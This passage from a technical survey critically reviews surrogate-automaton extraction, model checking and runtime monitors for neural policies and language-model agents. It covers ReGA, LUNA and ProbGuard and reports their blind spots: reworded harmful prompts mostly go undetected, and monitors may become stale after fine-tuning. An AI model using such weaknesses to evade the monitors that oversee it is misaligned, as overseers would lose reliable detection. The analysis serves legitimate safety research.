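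Both descriptions fit the recorded games because the games were deterministic. The same moves always produce the same images, so either the image or a count of the steps is enough to determine the next move. The transition table doesn't show which description is correct, because most of its roughly 141,000 cells (383 states by 369 observations) are probably for combinations that never occurred. The minimisation algorithm that Koul and colleagues used was designed for incomplete tables and can fill a blank cell with any value that allows a merge. A model checker's verdict that depends on such a cell reflects the algorithm's choice rather than the network's behaviour.

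These choices seem to matter in practice. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with random variation, merging reduced one machine's score from 204.9 to 147 and another's from 180.4 to 165, although it is supposed to preserve behaviour.

Danesh and colleagues also tested whether the remaining decisions served a purpose. They removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every branch without any loss. One decision in Pong had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. In CartPole, where the policy must balance a pole on a cart, two decision points remained. These made sense because the policy switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. In Lunar Lander, more than 90 percent of the decision points remained.

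The method worked less well on randomised versions of the Atari games, where different episodes mostly passed through different states. A table recorded from one set of episodes may therefore contain few of the transitions that occur in another set.

### Using counterexamples to retrain the policy

Carr and colleagues developed their procedure over three papers. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), they wrote the controller's memory rule by hand, for instance switching to a new node whenever an observation recurs, and the network supplied only the action probabilities. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020), they replaced the handwritten rule with one extracted by quantising. The 2021 version works as follows:

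1. Solve the task as if the policy could observe the full state, record runs of that solution, and train the network to imitate them.
2. Extract a controller, combine it with the POMDP, and check the resulting chain.
3. If the specification fails, collect the critical pairs of environment state and memory node, those from which the probability of success is too low.
4. Compute the average entropy of the controller's action probabilities at these pairs, on a scale from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally likely).
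5. If the entropy is above a threshold, generate new runs that start from the critical states and retrain the network. Otherwise, allow the controller more memory. Then return to step 2.

In the "blue" example, the controller that always goes up has an entropy of 0, so the procedure adds memory and finds the alternating controller.

High entropy is meant to indicate too little training, but it can also result from how the training runs were produced. On the first "blue", a network trained on the example's recorded runs goes up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, because the runs come from a solution that knew the true state. The entropy is 0.92, well above the example's threshold of 0.5, and more runs of the same kind would not reduce it.

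Training on such runs caused a larger problem in RockSample, where a rover should inspect rocks before drilling. A policy with full information never needs to inspect anything, so the action was missing from the training data, and the researchers had to force the rover to inspect rocks from time to time. The table compares a selection of the 2021 results with those of conventional POMDP solvers:

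| Task | Measure | Solver | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | probability of success | 0.93 (1,035 s) | 0.92 (160 s) |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 grid | probability of success | out of memory | 0.95 (312 s) |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 grid | probability of success | out of memory | 0.97 (61,350 s) |
| Slippery delivery, 4 × 4 grid | probability of success | 0.90 (5 s) | 0.80 (180 s) |
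| Maze with 5 extra rows | expected steps | 12.04 (132 s) | 13.29 (160 s) |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | expected reward | 19.23 (621 s) | 15.00 (251 s) |

Carr and colleagues describe the extracted policies as within 2 percent of the optimum, but the gap is larger in several rows of their results. The maze controller needs 10 percent more steps than the solver's policy, and the slippery-delivery controller's probability of success is 11 percent lower. The method's advantage is scale, since the 30 × 30 task has about four million states and the largest navigation task the solver completed has 1,088. For the larger task, the network learned from runs on a 10 × 10 grid, but the model checker evaluated the controller on the full grid, so the figure of 0.97 is valid for that controller, although nobody knows how far it is from the best possible value.

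Extracted memory also did much better than handwritten memory on large tasks. On a 25 × 25 grid with almost no informative observations, it reduced the expected number of steps from 531 to 35. Checking took little time on small tasks. For 5 × 5 navigation, it took about 2 of the 312 seconds, while training took about two thirds of the total. At 40 × 40, building and checking the chain became the bottleneck, and the procedure exceeded its 28-hour limit.

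### Deploying the controller or keeping the network

These probabilities apply to the extracted controller, and Carr and colleagues state that the guarantees do not directly carry over to the network. An engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the controller in place of the network. Extraction errors then reduce performance but can't invalidate the model checker's result, because the model checker checked the same controller that runs. The loss in performance can be large, as the halved score in Breakout shows. Carr and colleagues compare their controllers with other solvers but not with the original networks, so their results don't show how much extraction reduced performance.

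If the network stays in control, the gap remains and grows with the length of a run. Suppose the network and the controller choose the same action in 99 percent of steps. If the disagreements are independent, about 40 percent of 50-step runs contain at least one disagreement. After that, the environment may be in a state that the controller would never have reached, where nobody has measured how often the two agree.

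A third option is to deploy the quantised network. It differs from its extracted table only where the table has no entry, but many entries may be missing. With 64 three-valued units there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes, and the recordings for Pong contained fewer than 400. If the environment model and its set of observations are finite, an analyst could fill the gaps by running the quantised network on every reachable combination until no new ones appear. This requires the code to be inside the memory loop, as in the method of Koul and colleagues. Carr and colleagues place it just before the output layer, and they acknowledge that the same node, action and observation may then lead to different successors.

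*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticises the extraction method of Carr and colleagues for exponential growth. The number of possible codes does grow exponentially, but the number that occur depends on how varied the runs are, as Pong shows. The randomised Atari games are therefore better evidence of a scaling problem than the size of the hidden vector.

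### When the environment model is wrong

Whichever version an engineer deploys, the result also depends on the environment model. In the slippery-delivery task, an agent must travel back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle, and it may slip sideways at each step. On a 20 × 20 grid, the extracted controller succeeds with probability 0.99. Any fixed chance of a collision per trip would reduce the probability of succeeding forever to zero, so the controller must nearly always reach a route on which collisions are impossible in the model. If the real agent occasionally slipped further than the model allows and collided on one trip in 10,000, its true probability of succeeding forever would be zero, and its chance of a collision within 1,000 trips would be about 10 percent.

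Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, address this problem by learning a model of the environment from data and bounding the model's error. They start with a trained policy in an unknown environment, which may have continuous states and actions. They train a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that learns probability distributions) on recorded runs to learn a finite model of the environment, a mapping from real states to model states, and a simpler, *distilled* policy that can run in both the environment and the model. Standard model checkers can then analyse the distilled policy in the finite model.

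The bounds compare the distilled policy's behaviour in the real environment with its behaviour in the learned model. They do not compare the distilled policy with the original network, so they are useful only to someone who deploys the distilled policy. They also rest on three assumptions:

- The environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy it settles into a single long-run pattern of visits. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this.
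- Rewards are bounded.
- The mapping preserves labels, so an unsafe state never maps to a safe one.

For the risk of reaching an unsafe state, the argument is short. Let *L* be the average difference between the real and modelled probabilities of the next model state, measured by total variation (the largest difference for any set of states). The average runs over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. Let each step of delay multiply the value of reaching the target by a discount factor γ below 1. If *E* is the average error in this discounted probability, one step adds at most γ*L*, and the error from later steps carries over with a factor of γ. Hence *E* ≤ γ*E* + γ*L*, which gives

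*E* ≤ γ*L* / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times *L*. An average error of 1 percent per step therefore gives a bound of 0.99, which is almost useless for a probability. To reduce the bound to 0.05, *L* must be about 0.0005. Delgrange and colleagues provide PAC methods for estimating such quantities from samples, but by the Hoeffding formula, estimating an average to within 0.0005 with 95 percent confidence takes about 7.4 million samples.

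The bound is also on the average error, so the error in a rarely visited state can be much larger. If every episode begins in the same state and lasts 200 steps on average, that state accounts for about one visit in 200. The error in the risk computed from that state could then be up to 200 times the bound.

Unlike Carr and colleagues, Delgrange and colleagues don't need a known, finite environment model, but they assume that the policy can observe the full state and needs no memory. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues instead allow for several possible environments. They train a recurrent policy on a selection of POMDPs from a larger family and extract a controller from the observations and actions in its recorded runs. For the extraction, they propose either Alergia, a state-merging algorithm related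 to the one Dong and colleagues used, or a new way of training a recurrent network with an encoded hidden state. An analyst can combine one such controller with each POMDP in a finite family and use the worst result. This covers uncertainty about which model is correct, but not the possibility that all of them are wrong.

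## Runtime monitors that track a network's hidden states

An engineer can leave the network in control and run a surrogate beside it. At every step, a program reads the network's hidden vector, finds the abstract state it belongs to, and adds that state to a path through the surrogate. The program scores the path and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It needs no written rule because it compares the current run with recorded ones.

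### Scoring a path

One common score measures how unusual a path is. The analyst records the network in normal operation and counts how often each abstract state follows another. A path with many rare transitions looks suspicious. For another score, the analyst labels each recorded run as good or bad and calculates, for each abstract state, what share of the runs that visited it were good. A path through states with low shares looks suspicious.

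With either score, an alarm means that the run resembles past trouble or departs from past normality. It doesn't prove a violation, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove compliance. The screening network from the running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a monitor recovers the network's four states exactly and learns their transition probabilities from uniformly random sequences:

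| Sequence | Path | Transition probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| roos (forbidden) | q0, q1, q2, q0, q0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.44 |
| ras (permitted) | q0, q1, q0, q0 | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.42 |

The forbidden sequence looks slightly more normal to the monitor than the permitted one. The network loses the record of the read when it moves from q2 to q0, which is the most common move out of q2, partly because an approval also causes it. Recording the input symbols too would not expose the failure, because the network makes this move every time it reads an o in q2, and a monitor trained on the network's usual behaviour accepts faults that occur consistently. A monitor that uses the specification's own table, in contrast, detects the violation as soon as the s arrives.

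### Recurrent networks

The method began as a way to test speech recognition. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) ran a network on its training recordings, projected its hidden vectors onto a few directions, and grouped them with a fixed grid. Counting the moves between grid cells for different inputs gives a Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities depend on the input as well as the current cell.

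Du and colleagues used this model to measure coverage, meaning how much of the network's behaviour a set of tests exercised. Their program alters a recording, for example by adding background noise or changing the volume. If the transcript then differs too much from the expected one, the program reports a defect. Otherwise, the program keeps the altered recording for further changes if the recording increases coverage, for instance by reaching cells or transitions that no earlier recording reached.

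A year later, Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of model in *DeepStellar* to detect inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a network err. They defined two measures of how similar the paths of two inputs are, and applied the method to networks for image classification and speech recognition. They reported 97 percent accuracy in detecting these attacks, but a single accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it gives little information about either.

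Later experiments mostly report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

Dong and colleagues used their probabilistic automata to detect manipulated film reviews. The detector's score is the ratio of the probabilities that the automaton assigns to the two verdicts:

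*T* = *P*(the network's verdict) / *P*(the other verdict)

A low ratio triggers the alarm. The reasoning is that an attacker usually changes a text only just enough to flip the network's verdict, so the altered text stays close to the boundary between positive and negative. To test this, Dong and colleagues altered reviews with a tool called TextBugger and mixed 1,000 originals with 1,000 altered versions. The AUC depended on the number of clusters:

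| Reviews | Network | 2 clusters | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| IMDb | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | GRU | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The reported average AUCs of 0.85 and 0.93 match the results with the best number of clusters for each network. Averaged over all five numbers of clusters, the AUC is 0.79 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.87 for IMDb. The AUC also had no clear relation to the automaton's fidelity, so an analyst can't find the best detector by choosing the most faithful automaton.

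Dong and colleagues did not test whether the automaton detects more than an obvious baseline, the network's own confidence. The probability that the network outputs for its verdict should also be low near the boundary. An attacker who pushed a text further past the boundary might escape both methods.

### A general monitor for language models

A language model has far more internal numbers to track. The hidden state of a Llama model with seven billion parameters has 131,072 entries per token across all 32 layers. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried 180 designs for a surrogate of such models. The designs differed in how many directions they kept, whether they grouped hidden states with a grid or by clustering, and how many abstract states they used. Some were Markov chains, and others were hidden Markov models, which add a layer of unobserved states behind the abstract ones.

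The experiments tested whether three open models could be monitored for unusual style, adversarial text and faulty answers. The text in an unusual style included sentences rewritten in Shakespearean English, and the adversarial text had been manipulated word by word. For both, the score was the average probability of the transitions. The faulty answers were untrue replies to the questions in TruthfulQA, Python programs that failed their tests (HumanEval and MBPP), and wrong summaries of code (CodeSearchNet and TL-CodeSum). For these, each abstract state had a value equal to the average correctness of the answers that had passed through it, and the score was the average of these values over the states visited.

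| Task | Model | Designs with a significant difference | Their average AUC | Best AUC | Abstract states in the best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca 7B | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 200 |
| Unusual style | Llama 2 7B | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 200 |
| Manipulated text | Alpaca 7B | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 | over 100 billion |
| Manipulated text | Llama 2 7B | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 | about 760,000 |
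| TruthfulQA | Alpaca 7B | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 125 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 400 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 600 |
| MBPP | CodeLlama 13B | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 100,000 |
| CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama 13B | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 200 |
| TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama 13B | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 200 |

Song and colleagues call the method effective because these values exceed 0.5, which is a low threshold. The table also makes the method look better than it is, in two ways. First, the averages exclude every design that showed no significant difference between normal and abnormal runs. These were more than a third of the designs for HumanEval and four fifths for TruthfulQA on Alpaca. Second, the best values come from choosing among up to 180 designs after seeing the results. HumanEval, which has the highest value, has only 164 problems.

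No single design suited every task, but the top five designs on each task all used Markov chains. Song and colleagues recommend a set of quality measures for choosing a design in advance. The measure that tracked the AUC most closely compares the surrogate's scores with the true labels of test runs, so an analyst needs labelled failures to use it.

The largest surrogate has 100 billion grid cells. The 11,484 manipulated texts can reach only a minute fraction of them, and many of the cells they reach contain very few vectors. A chain this sparse mainly records whether a transition has occurred before, and its probabilities add little information.

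### Directions that separate safe from harmful text

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, reduce the problem by monitoring only harmfulness. They discard most of the hidden vector and keep a few directions that distinguish safe from harmful text. For each language model, they build the monitor as follows:

1. Collect 256 safe and 64 harmful prompts, and as many conversations of each kind, for a total of 640 texts.
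2. Run the model on them, take the hidden vectors from its middle layer, and keep the eight directions in which these vectors vary most.
3. Cluster the results into 32 abstract states, and give each state a score equal to the share of safe texts in it.
4. Run the safe texts token by token and count the transitions, which gives a Markov chain of safe behaviour.
5. In use, add the scores of the last three states to the probabilities of the two transitions between them, and raise an alarm if the total is too low.

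Step 2 doesn't use the labels, so it finds useful directions only because the analyst has chosen texts that differ mainly in harmfulness. The scores in step 3 also depend on the mix of examples. Safe texts outnumber harmful ones four to one, so a state reached by the same proportion of each gets a score of 0.8.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the score with paths of five states. One prompt asks the model Vicuna for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Its path spends three steps in a state that scores 0.92 and the last two in a state that scores 0.12. The state scores add up to 3.00, and the transition probabilities (0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00) add up to 1.77. The total of 4.77 is below the threshold of 5.34, so the monitor raises an alarm. The path for a harmless question about singing without drawing attention also includes two rare transitions, but all its states score at least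 0.80, and the monitor raises no alarm.

The transition score measures predictability as well as normality, a weakness that this example doesn't show. If safe texts leave a state for four different successors equally often, each of these ordinary moves adds only 0.25 to the score, while a move from a state to its single usual successor adds almost 1.

In the main test, the average AUROC across six open models with seven billion parameters each was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations. For conversations, the monitor uses the lower of two scores, one for the prompt and one for the whole exchange. Five of the models reached at least 0.983 on both, while Koala reached 0.890 for prompts and 0.925 for conversations. Versions of three of the models with 13 or 14 billion parameters did about as well as the smaller ones.

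These figures come from data that made the task easier. In both training and testing, all the safe texts came from the Alpaca dataset and all the harmful ones from AdvBench. The datasets differ in more than harmfulness, for instance in how people wrote them, so a monitor can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from.

### What the automaton contributes

A simpler monitor would apply a classifier directly to the hidden vector and ignore the path. The automaton is worth its extra complexity only if the transitions carry information that the individual vectors lack. Wei and colleagues tested the two parts of their score separately:

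| Score | AUROC, prompts | AUROC, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States alone | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| Transitions alone | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| Both | 0.975 | 0.985 |

The AUROC is about 0.05 higher with transitions, but some of this gain may come from pooling positions. The first two rows appear to average the AUROCs of single positions in the path, while the last row scores the sum over all positions, and summing three noisy readings usually gives a better score than any one of them. For Qwen, the states alone reached 1.000 on prompts and the combined score reached 0.998.

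The comparison with a classifier doesn't resolve the question either. Wei and colleagues trained a small three-layer neural network on the hidden vectors and compared it with their own monitor, ReGA, and with a general-purpose Markov chain of the kind used in LUNA. The table gives results at two thresholds. The "most accurate" threshold makes the fewest errors on the training texts, and the "lenient" one is the lowest score of any safe training text. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, and the chat prompts come from ordinary users.

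| Monitor | HarmBench requests detected: most accurate / lenient | Chat prompts wrongly flagged: most accurate / lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer classifier | 56% / 28% | 1% / 0% |
| General-purpose Markov chain | 21% / 2% | 13% / 5% |
| ReGA | 81% / 74% | 3% / 2% |

ReGA detects many more harmful requests than the classifier, but it also raises more false alarms. With a looser threshold, the classifier might detect more requests at ReGA's false-alarm rate. Without the classifier's AUROC, or its detection rate at that false-alarm rate, we can't tell which monitor ranks the prompts better. The classifier's task was also difficult because it had to learn from a few hundred texts with thousands of numbers each, while ReGA worked with eight.

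The most informative comparison is between the two Markov chains. One detects 81 percent of the HarmBench requests and the other 21 percent. Tracking states and transitions can't account for this difference, because both chains do it. The chains differ mainly in their choice of directions and training texts, which a plain classifier could use just as well.

A fairer test would give the same eight numbers at the same three tokens to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Wei and colleagues did not do this, but their other results suggest that the classifier would do well on the main test. The monitor for Vicuna reached an AUROC of 0.988 on prompts with only two directions and eight abstract states. Across five random starts of the clustering, Vicuna's result ranged from 0.965 to 1.000, so small differences between designs mean little.

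LUNA's score for faulty answers only averages the values of the states and doesn't use the transitions. The study's best result, 0.90 on HumanEval, is therefore no evidence for tracking transitions. Song and colleagues discuss two existing methods that work directly on a model's activations, but they don't compare them in an experiment. They argue that those methods examine an answer only after the model has finished it, whereas an abstract model can follow it word by word. That is how researchers had used the methods, but a classifier that takes one hidden vector as input can also run at every token.

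The path makes an alarm easier to investigate. When Alpaca or Llama gives an untrue answer, an operator can look for the word at which the path enters a state with a poor record. In an example from Song and colleagues, the path for the answer "Water vapor is denser than air" enters an abnormal state at "denser". Plotting a classifier's score for every token would also locate the word, but it would not show whether the state or the move into it was unusual. The path offers no further explanation, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret the clusters.

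### Other data, disguised requests and false alarms

ReGA detected an average of 87 percent of harmful texts from unseen datasets across six models at the most accurate threshold, and 83 percent at the lenient one. At the most accurate threshold, Koala's monitor detected 53 percent, while the other five detected between 91 and 100 percent. In a separate collection sorted by topic, the monitors detected 72 percent of requests for hate speech, 47 percent of requests for help with crimes, and 36 percent of requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional.

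Disguised requests were much harder to detect. Wei and colleagues tested the monitors on harmful prompts reworded to get past a model's safeguards. The monitors caught 35 percent of these at the most accurate threshold and 27 percent at the lenient one. On the most varied collection, the figures were 14 and 9 percent. They describe the protection as useful, and it may be as one layer among several. But a monitor that misses about two thirds of disguised requests at its better setting can't be the main defence against people trying to evade it.

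On harmless prompts and conversations from new datasets, the false-alarm rate averaged 3 percent at the most accurate threshold and about 1 percent at the lenient one. The rate was higher in some cases. For example, Qwen's monitor flagged 19 percent of one harmless collection at the most accurate threshold. When harmful requests are rare, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false.

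The AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low false-alarm rates because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Koala's monitor had an AUROC of 0.890 on prompts, but at the lenient threshold its accuracy was 61 percent on a test set split evenly between safe and harmful prompts. If nearly all the safe prompts passed, the monitor detected about 22 percent of the harmful ones.

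An operator might need a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, and Wei and colleagues don't report how many harmful texts their monitor would detect at that rate. They could not have measured this with their data, because the lenient threshold depends on the lowest score among 512 safe training texts, and they used at most 1,000 texts from each test dataset.

They also did not test a monitor after fine-tuning the model it monitors. Further training can change the hidden vectors, so the old directions, cluster centres and transition counts may no longer fit. The monitor would still return a score for every prompt, with no sign that the scores were no longer meaningful. Until someone measures this effect, it is safer to rebuild the monitor and recheck its thresholds after every update.

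### Running cost and access

Rebuilding a monitor is quick. Wei and colleagues report 42 seconds to build one and about 0.01 seconds to check a prompt. Using the language model itself to judge the prompt took 2.86 seconds. The model computes the hidden vectors anyway, so the monitor only has to project them, find the nearest cluster centre and look up a few numbers. This makes it faster than a second run of the model, but no faster than a classifier, which also took about 0.01 seconds. Finding a good design can take much more computation. Song and colleagues used over 6,300 hours of processor time for their experiments.

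All these monitors need the network's hidden vectors. A model's developer has access to them, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. A company that uses a closed model through its provider's interface usually sees only the text and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can't use such a monitor unless the provider exposes the vectors or runs the monitor.

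## Runtime monitors that predict a violation before it happens

A monitor that combines the specification with a model of the system can warn before a violation occurs. Unlike an anomaly score, the warning can be traced to a stated rule.

### Looking ahead in the product

In the running example, a single s from "pending" breaks the rule, so by the specification's table every pending moment is one step away from a violation. The surrogate adds the information that the network blocks a send in q1 and q2. In the product, the shortest path to a violation that the network lets through therefore depends on the pair:

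| Surrogate state while "pending" | Shortest path to a violation | Steps | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | oos | 3 | 1/32 |
| q2 | os | 2 | 3/32 |
| q0 | s | 1 | 11/32 |

A single backward search from the violating pairs finds all the distances. It gives distance 1 to every pair that leads to a violating pair in one step, distance 2 to the predecessors of those pairs, and so on. The monitor stores the results and looks one up after each event. An operator could then require approval only when the distance falls to 1, instead of after every read. The distance can also rise again. If the assistant reads another file at q0, the network returns to q1 and the distance goes back to 3.

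A distance counts steps but does not reflect how likely they are. The last column gives the probability that the network passes an unapproved send before an approval arrives or the network blocks the session, assuming all four symbols are equally likely at every step. These values come from the reachability equations for Markov chains. Calculating them also requires a model of the assistant, because the assistant produces the symbols and the network only screens them.

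An error in the surrogate affects the forecast but not the detection. The specification's half of each pair depends only on the events, so the monitor still recognises an unapproved send when it happens. With L\*'s three-state hypothesis as the surrogate, however, no violation would be reachable, so the monitor would never warn of one in advance. For forecasts that come from a language model, Ferrando proposes that the monitor discard them when they are unreliable and return to ordinary verdicts. This fallback would suit forecasts from an extracted surrogate as well.

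### How ProbGuard computes the risk

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025 as *Pro2Guard*, applies this kind of look-ahead to whole agents. Its surrogate describes the agent together with its surroundings and, unlike the monitors that track hidden states, uses nothing from inside the network. It therefore also works for closed models and for controllers without a language model.

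One ProbGuard example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The analyst expresses the rule through *predicates*, yes-or-no questions about the observed situation: is the stove on, is the robot in the kitchen, and has its absence reached the limit? The answers together form the abstract state. With *n* predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states, and the analyst removes the impossible ones. ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities from counts over recorded runs. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, or 16.85 percent. ProbGuard also applies Laplace smoothing with a constant of 1.

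The predicates don't record elapsed time, so rules with deadlines need extra memory. For example, a car must start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues track this with a countdown automaton. It is normally idle, jumps to 100 when the light turns green, and drops by one every tenth of a second. It becomes idle again if the car moves, and enters an absorbing "violated" state if the time runs out. In the product of this automaton and the Markov chain, missing the deadline means reaching that state. As printed, the automaton still accepts a response one step after the deadline. The extra step hardly matters for a limit of 100 steps, but it matters more for another of their rules, which allows only two.

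The model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. The basic query has no time limit, so it gives useful values only if runs can also end safely. In the household version, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, which the agent can ignore. The warning includes the rule, the current state, and the dangerous transition with its probability. In one example, the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor issues a warning that is meant to make the agent turn off the stove before it leaves.

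Running PRISM took 430 milliseconds per decision on average. Since the chain does not change during operation, the monitor can store the results, which reduced the time to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and to less than 50 milliseconds for chains with 32 states. In driving, each check took about 100 milliseconds.

### Halting and re-prompting

For the household experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, controlled an agent in simulated tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned a chain for each task from 30 recorded runs. The last column of the table divides the drop in completed tasks by the drop in unsafe runs:

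| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

The strictest halting rule avoided 94 percent of the unsafe runs but lost 82 percent of the completed tasks. About 87 percent of runs ended neither unsafe nor completed, so the monitor achieved much of its safety by stopping most runs.

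The table also suggests how well the predictions separate good runs from bad ones. The two percentages in the first row add up to 100, so every unmonitored run seems to have either become unsafe or completed. If the runs at each threshold would have ended in the same proportions without halting, the four thresholds together correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.63. The predicted probabilities look too pessimistic. At θ = 0.3, an accurate monitor would halt only runs with at least a 70 percent chance of becoming unsafe, but under the same assumption, about 52 percent of the runs halted at that threshold would have become unsafe.

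Re-prompting did much better. Halting at θ = 0.3 completed about as many tasks but left twice as many unsafe runs. The experiment lacks a control in which the agent receives the same warning at arbitrary moments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the prediction and how much from reminding the agent of the rule.

The right threshold depends on how bad a violation is. Suppose that one violation does as much harm as losing *C* completed tasks, and that a run with safety probability *P* will otherwise either violate the rule or complete its task. Halting is worthwhile if (1 − *P*)*C* is greater than *P*, which gives the threshold

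θ = *C* / (1 + *C*)

A threshold of 0.9 therefore implies that a violation is nine times as bad as a lost task, and 0.5 implies that they are equally bad. This formula assumes accurate probabilities, so the measured rates are a better guide here. Switching from re-prompting to halting at θ = 0.9 prevents 11.5 more unsafe runs per hundred but loses 37.3 more completed tasks, which is over three tasks for each violation avoided. Halting is worth that loss to prevent a kitchen fire but not a broken cup.

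Interrupting an agent can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail, with an AUC of 0.94 on new tasks. When its prediction crossed a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On multi-step research questions, undoing actions lowered the success rate of a MiniMax-M2.1 agent from 64 to 38 percent, while a GLM-4.7 agent stayed at 70.3 percent.

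Their explanation uses three quantities. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of these that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

so intervening helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a household simulation, a pilot with 50 tasks gave *p* ≈ 0.89, *r* ≈ 0.12 and *d* ≈ 0.56. The condition requires a failure rate above 0.82, so the pilot predicted a gain, of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best of four variants raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

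Vasudev and colleagues also ran the control that the ProbGuard experiment lacks. An agent based on Qwen-3-8B answered 57 percent of the research questions correctly without intervention, 51 percent with the trained predictor, and 49 percent when the system intervened equally often at random. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the interventions themselves, not from bad predictions. The researchers measured task success, though, and an operator may accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for fewer violations. Before anyone deploys the monitor, a similar pilot that counts unsafe runs separately would show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

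### Warnings in simulated driving

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten control logic and contains no language model. The table gives the average time, in seconds, between the first warning and the violation:

| Scenario | Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
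| 2 | Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3 | No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4 | Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5 | Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6 | No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7 | Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms carry no information. Among the reported settings, the monitor is usable only at θ = 0.3, where its warnings range from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. In three of the seven scenarios, they are shorter than one second. The check alone takes a tenth of a second, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest running it only once in every ten control cycles, or up to a second apart. Some of the short warnings would then arrive too late to be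 useful.

The training data may contribute to the high false-alarm rates. The chains come from scenarios that the researchers chose because they lead to violations, so an ordinary drive through similar situations may look riskier than it is.

REDriver, an older monitor, uses quantities such as speed and distance to measure how close the car is to breaking a rule. ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver at its strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which monitor makes better predictions.

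### What thirty runs can support

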